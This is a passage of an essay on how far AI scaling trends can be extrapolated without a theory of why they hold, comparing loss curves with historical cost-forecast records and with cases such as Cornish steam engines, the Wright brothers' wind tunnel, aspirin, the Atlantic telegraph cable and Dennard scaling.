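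Farmer and Lafond checked their formula for forecast errors against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Some trends had changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. For solar panels, they used 33 yearly price changes to estimate a probability of about 5 percent that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

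Their success rate may be somewhat inflated. They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies they started with, including nuclear power, because costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They tested for this using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even the remaining technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast beyond 11 years, though there was little data for forecasts that far ahead.

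The same formula gives a rough idea of how far to trust a trend as short as that of large language models. Suppose a measure of AI has improved twofold a year for six years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, and their fitted line gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.55 in natural logs for a technology improving at this rate. The table applies their formula, allowing for the tendency of shocks to continue.

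| Years ahead | Forecast improvement | Range that should be right about two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.1- to 3.6-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 4- to 270-fold |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 25- to 40,000-fold |

These ranges are very wide, but even the low end for ten years is a large improvement. The forecaster can be fairly confident that progress will continue, but much less confident about how much.

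### When the cause does matter

A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), applied the random-walk method to Wright's law, using 51 technologies. It explicitly takes no position on what causes the law. The forecasts assumed that future production was already known, which should have been a large advantage, but Wright's law still did only slightly better than a simple trend over time. This is because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, so time and production rise together and predict cost about equally well.

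The time trend and Wright's law give different forecasts if production growth changes. Solar panel prices fell by about 11 percent a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. If both trends continue, both methods predict a 70 percent fall in price over ten years. If production growth halves, the time trend still predicts a fall of 70 percent, but Wright's law predicts only 45 percent. Anyone choosing between these forecasts needs to know whether production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that the causation may also run the other way, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

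For AI, the lack of a theory of what causes the trend matters most if growth in the inputs slows. Charts of capability against date give reasonable forecasts if compute, spending and research effort keep growing as they have. If that growth slows, as it might because of chip supply, forecasters need to know how much of the progress came from each input.

For loss, researchers are in a better position than historians of technology because they can choose the amount of compute themselves. Lafond and colleagues show that forecasters can estimate the effect of production more accurately if its growth has varied a lot. In a scaling experiment, researchers vary compute by a factor of thousands while keeping the recipe the same. This also lets them establish that compute lowers the loss, even if they don't know how.

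### Are costs a fair comparison for loss?

The record of cost forecasts probably makes short extensions of a loss curve look riskier than they are. A wage rise or a shortage of raw materials can affect a product's cost for years, but each training run starts afresh, so an unlucky result in one doesn't carry over to the next. This helps explain how Marin's forecast could be so accurate.

The comparison with cost trends may be too reassuring when extrapolating far ahead. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and the simple cost formulas have no lower limit. Loss does have a lower limit, and researchers disagree about where it is. The formula for the error of cost forecasts also assumes that the forecaster has the right kind of curve and is uncertain only about its slope, but the shape of the loss curve is one of the main uncertainties.

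Cost trends are a closer match for the falling price of using AI, or for improvement in training methods, since these also depend on what many companies do over several years. But the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, fell about 2.3-fold a year, while Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Farmer and Lafond also warn that a forecast needs a unit that keeps the same meaning over time, such as a kilowatt-hour. A point on a capability index doesn't clearly have this property.

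### Wide error bars or no forecast?

Researchers have forecast loss one order of magnitude beyond their data, usually to within a few percent, so not knowing why the trend holds is no reason to distrust forecasts at that range. It does justify wide error bars on forecasts five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Much of the uncertainty about loss in a given year then comes from the inputs, such as how fast compute grows. With the exponent from the Chinchilla refit, ten years of fivefold annual growth in compute would leave about 6 percent of the initial reducible loss, while ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would leave about 20 percent.

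The argument is most convincing for new abilities, because developers can't reliably tell when a model will first do something no model has done. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the scaling laws for loss don't predict this. But that uncertainty is no more reason to expect an early plateau than a sudden advance. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, the night before news of the proof, someone at dinner asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

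Refusing to forecast would not avoid these errors. A company deciding whether to start a data center that takes two years to build has to assume something about what the next models will be worth, and so does a government deciding whether to prepare for them. Even without a theory of why loss falls, they can allow for a wide range of outcomes and revise their plans after each large training run.

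## Technologies that worked before they were understood

People have often relied on inventions they couldn't explain, which is one answer to the demand for a theory. Machine learning researchers argued about this in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as saying that "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but little idea why.

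Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", with examples including the telescope, the steam engine and the airplane. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. Waiting for theory can delay the use of methods that work. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

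The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems alongside them. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) wrote that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. Scaling experiments that vary model size and data while keeping the training recipe fixed meet much of that demand, even without a theory of why loss falls.

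Thomas Krendl Gilbert later told VentureBeat that LeCun's comparison fails because earlier engineers built on natural science that already explained the mechanisms. The history of steam and flight only partly supports this. LeCun made the comparison to defend using methods before anyone can explain them, and he has since doubted that larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence. The same examples would support an argument that scaling will continue only if the old inventions also kept improving at a steady pace.

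### Steam engines and the Cornish records

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Experimenters had already demonstrated atmospheric pressure in the previous century, but nobody knew how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat.

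But engineers could measure it. They recorded an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The table combines figures from Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, and William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes a pound of coal holds 11 million foot-pounds of energy.

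| Engines | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Newcomen engine improved by Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| Watt's fully developed engine | 26 | 2.8% |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 | over 5% |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | about 11% |

John Smeaton improved the steam engine by building a small model and changing one part at a time. James Watt added a separate condenser, so the engine no longer had to cool and reheat its cylinder at every stroke. The later gains came from Cornwall, where fuel was expensive because mines had to import their coal by sea.

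Progress there was uneven. When Watt's patent expired in 1800, mine owners were so relieved to stop paying royalties that they neglected their engines for a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick introduced a high-pressure design and let others copy it. Engineers could now see which engines performed best and make small changes to them. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* dates the rapid improvement to roughly 1811 to 1846, after which returns diminished. Mining also went into recession after the 1850s, so companies had less reason to build better engines.

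Most of this happened without help from theory. In 1824, 13 years after the Cornish engineers began publishing their results, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that attempts to improve heat engines were "still directed almost by chance". He asked whether this improvement had a limit, and argued that it did. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold body to a hot one. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace. The rest would be work gained from nothing, which Carnot considered impossible.

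Physicists later turned this into a formula. The largest share of heat that an engine can convert to work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 140 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/413, or 24 percent. It doesn't depend on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else, so engineers who wanted a higher limit had to look for higher temperatures, not a better fluid.

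Pole's figures imply that the average Cornish engine improved by about 2.5 percent a year from 1821 to the early 1840s. At that rate it would have passed Carnot's 24 percent limit in about 60 years. Anyone extrapolating the records would have needed Carnot's formula to rule this out. But the formula would not have shown when improvement would slow, which happened while even the best engines were below half of the limit.

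A wrong theory could be worse than no theory. Arthur Woolf designed an engine around a false theory of steam and, when it failed, searched for a piston leak that did not exist. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023, on the site Technics History) describes how Woolf eventually beat Watt's efficiency after years of trial and error. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate a maximum duty of 44 million and concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated. Within a few years the average Cornish engine had passed that figure.

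Palmer and Carnot both started from the mistaken idea that heat is an indestructible fluid. According to the editor's introduction to Carnot and Kelvin's *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, Carnot's main results did not depend on this idea, and they went largely unnoticed until Émile Clapeyron and William Thomson took them up. People who announce a theoretical limit for language models could, like Palmer, be relying on a mistaken theory.

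### Wings before wing theory

The Wright brothers started with a formula for lift but no theory of why wings produce it. The formula multiplied together the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, and two measured coefficients. The Smeaton coefficient accounted for the pressure of moving air, and the lift coefficient depended on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers took the values from earlier experimenters, but according to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the predicted lift.

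The Wright brothers' flights suggested that the Smeaton coefficient was about 0.0033 rather than the accepted 0.005. This correction lowers the predicted lift to 66 percent of the original figure, but the measured lift was still only half of that. To find out why, they built a wind tunnel and tested between 100 and 200 small wings. They then chose the most promising for careful tests, changing one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts this second set at 38 wings, each tested at 45 angles. To the brothers' surprise, the lift tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal were largely correct, but the curve of his wings was inefficient.

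The Wright brothers used the results to design their successful glider of 1902 and the propellers of their powered airplane of 1903. Aircraft improved quickly, and by 1913 the French pilot Maurice Prévost had flown at more than 120 miles an hour. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowsky had by then worked out how the circulation of air around a wing produces lift, but designers still relied mostly on tests and experience. Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for wings of finite length in 1918.

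Prandtl's theory let designers calculate the drag of wings that nobody had built. Air flows around a wing's tips from the high-pressure side to the low-pressure side, so producing lift also creates drag. For a given area and lift, doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its width roughly halves this drag. The Wrights could have found the same pattern by testing enough wings, but the theory also explained it and gave a lower limit for this drag.

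Gilbert's objection has some merit here, because the Wrights understood forces and airflow well enough to know what to measure. But their problem was more like that of language model developers than Gilbert allows. The Wrights knew the parts and could measure the result, but had to find out by experiment how the parts affected it.

### A drug that worked and a cable that didn't

A technology can be useful for decades without anyone understanding how it works or improving it much. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors soon knew that it relieved pain and fever. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane found that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. The drug had hardly changed in those 72 years.

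The mechanism explained why aspirin had several apparently unrelated effects, including stomach damage, since some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. It also helped to establish a new use for aspirin, preventing heart attacks. Blood platelets need a related substance to form clots. Aspirin disables the enzyme that makes it, and platelets can't replace that enzyme, so a small dose works for days. At least one American doctor had recommended aspirin against heart attacks around 1950, but large trials came only after Vane's discovery.

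Understanding the mechanism did not guarantee a better product, however. It led drug companies to design painkillers that would spare the stomach, but Merck withdrew one of the best known, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke.

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, finished in August 1858, is a case where practical experience misled. Its electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, had trained as a surgeon and learned about telegraphy by experiment. Thomson, the physicist who later revived Carnot's work, had calculated that a long undersea cable would blur and delay its signals. The copper wire, its insulation and the surrounding seawater store charge, so the current at the far end builds up gradually. The delay is proportional to

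R · C · L²

where R is the wire's resistance per mile, C is its capacity to store charge per mile and L is its length. Whitehouse called the law "a fiction of the schools" and claimed from his own tests that delay grew roughly in proportion to length.

These rules predict very different delays across an ocean. If a signal took 0.1 seconds to cross 250 miles, it would take 0.8 seconds to cross 2,000 miles by Whitehouse's rule and 6.4 seconds by Thomson's. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took about 16 hours to send. Whitehouse applied around 2,000 volts to force signals through, and the cable stopped working within weeks. His treatment probably hastened the failure, but the cable was also badly made, so better theory alone might not have saved it.

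Thomson's law implied that a cable needed thicker copper, to lower R, and thicker insulation, to keep C from rising. The successful cable of 1866 had more insulation and almost three times as much copper per mile, and operators read its faint signals with a sensitive detector that Thomson had invented. The cable carried about eight words a minute.

Cornish engineers could correct a bad design in the next engine, but the cable company had only a few expensive attempts, and the full-length cable behaved differently from the shorter ones Whitehouse had tested. Developers who plan a much larger training run using the wrong formula are in a similar position, unless they first test the formula on runs of intermediate size.

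### What stopped other long trends

Dennard scaling was a trend whose mechanism engineers understood from the start. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how to shrink a transistor without making a chip run hotter. The power a transistor uses is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is now the transistor's capacitance, V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If every length and the voltage fall by a factor k, capacitance also falls by k and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Power per transistor then changes by

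(1/k) · (1/k²) · k = 1/k²

Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimeter stays the same.

By the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage at this pace. A transistor leaks current even when it is off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from its switching threshold. At constant voltage, the same shrinkage and increase in speed would have multiplied the heat per square millimeter by k², or about two per generation. This is a large part of why clock speeds stopped rising. The 1974 paper had noted that this leakage does not scale with the rest of the transistor, but it did not predict the year in which the trend would end.

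Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years or so, has slowed but not stopped. Intel took about five years, from 2014 to 2019, to get from one generation of its manufacturing process to volume production of the next. Making smaller features had become so difficult and expensive that the trend slowed long before chips reached their ultimate physical limits. Engineers had always known that components can't be smaller than atoms, but this didn't help them much in predicting when the trend would end, and many forecasts of its end came decades too early.

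Distance from a theoretical limit is also a poor guide to how much progress remains in practice. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary, reports that today's chips are within six orders of magnitude of the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That would leave room for almost 20 more doublings of efficiency, but improvement in computation per unit of energy has begun to slow. The six largest data center companies are instead on course to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure this year.

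Airliners reached a point where flying faster was possible but hardly worth the money. Their cruising speeds roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and 1960, from about 200 miles an hour to nearly 600. Another tripling would have brought them to about 1,800 by the mid-1980s. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at more than 1,300. That was fast enough to keep the trend going for some time, but Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Airlines retired it in 2003 and never replaced it. Aerodynamic theory had predicted the extra drag at supersonic speeds decades earlier, but it had not predicted how many passengers would pay to save a few hours.

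Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether language models will follow the same path as airliners, which still look much like the 747. The comparison comes from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, who noted that Boeing treated the 747 as a secondary project while its main effort went into a supersonic airliner. Raffel accepts that scaling laws give some scientific basis for expecting better models, but doubts that the improvement will always justify the cost. Someone who wants a taco recipe, for example, doesn't need a model that can solve open mathematical problems. In another of Raffel's examples, a programmer asked a powerful model to fix a small display bug, and it built an elaborate testing system before changing two lines. A weaker model with the right tools might have done better.

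The comparison with airliner speed is a good argument about many everyday uses, but it has weaknesses. A faster airliner takes people to the same places sooner, while a more capable model can complete tasks that earlier models couldn't do at all. The price of a given AI capability also falls many times over in a year, whereas supersonic flight stayed expensive. Scaling could still stop, as increases in airliner speed did, if too few customers will pay for the next improvement, even if the technology could still improve and loss would keep falling along the same curve.

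### Which techniques people remember

The history of steam and flight supports LeCun's original point. A device can work before anyone explains it, and experimenters can improve it a great deal by measuring results and changing one thing at a time. Language models also worked before anyone explained them, and experimenters have already improved them a great deal in this way.

Technologies that work before they are understood don't necessarily improve at a steady rate. The efficiency of Cornish engines stagnated, rose for about 35 years and then levelled off, and changes in theory had little to do with any of it. None of the theories in these cases predicted when a trend would end, but Carnot's and Thomson's did show which changes would help and what would happen outside the tested range. A confirmed theory of the loss curve could do the same for developers.

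The usual examples also come from a biased sample. The steam engine is famous, but few people remember techniques that worked for a while and then stalled. Suppose 10 of 100 unexplained techniques keep improving for decades and the other 90 stall. If people remember nine of the successes and nine of the failures, half the examples they remember will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten.

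Many attempts at flight failed before 1903. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall that Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, that Clément Ader's government-funded machine failed, and that Lilienthal and another glider pilot died in their experiments. A list of inventions that preceded their theories includes the Wrights but leaves these people out. Cryptography has a longer record of failure. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the field before Claude Shannon's work and public-key methods to alchemy. For centuries people trusted ciphers mainly because nobody was known to have broken them. One was known as "the indecipherable cipher" until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863.

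The bias can also work the other way. If researchers had never returned to neural networks, few people would now cite them as a promising method that the field dropped for lack of a theory. To estimate how often unexplained techniques keep improving, historians would need a list of techniques made before anyone knew the outcomes. The cost records that Farmer and Lafond used are closer to this than a handful of famous inventions, though they are also somewhat selective.
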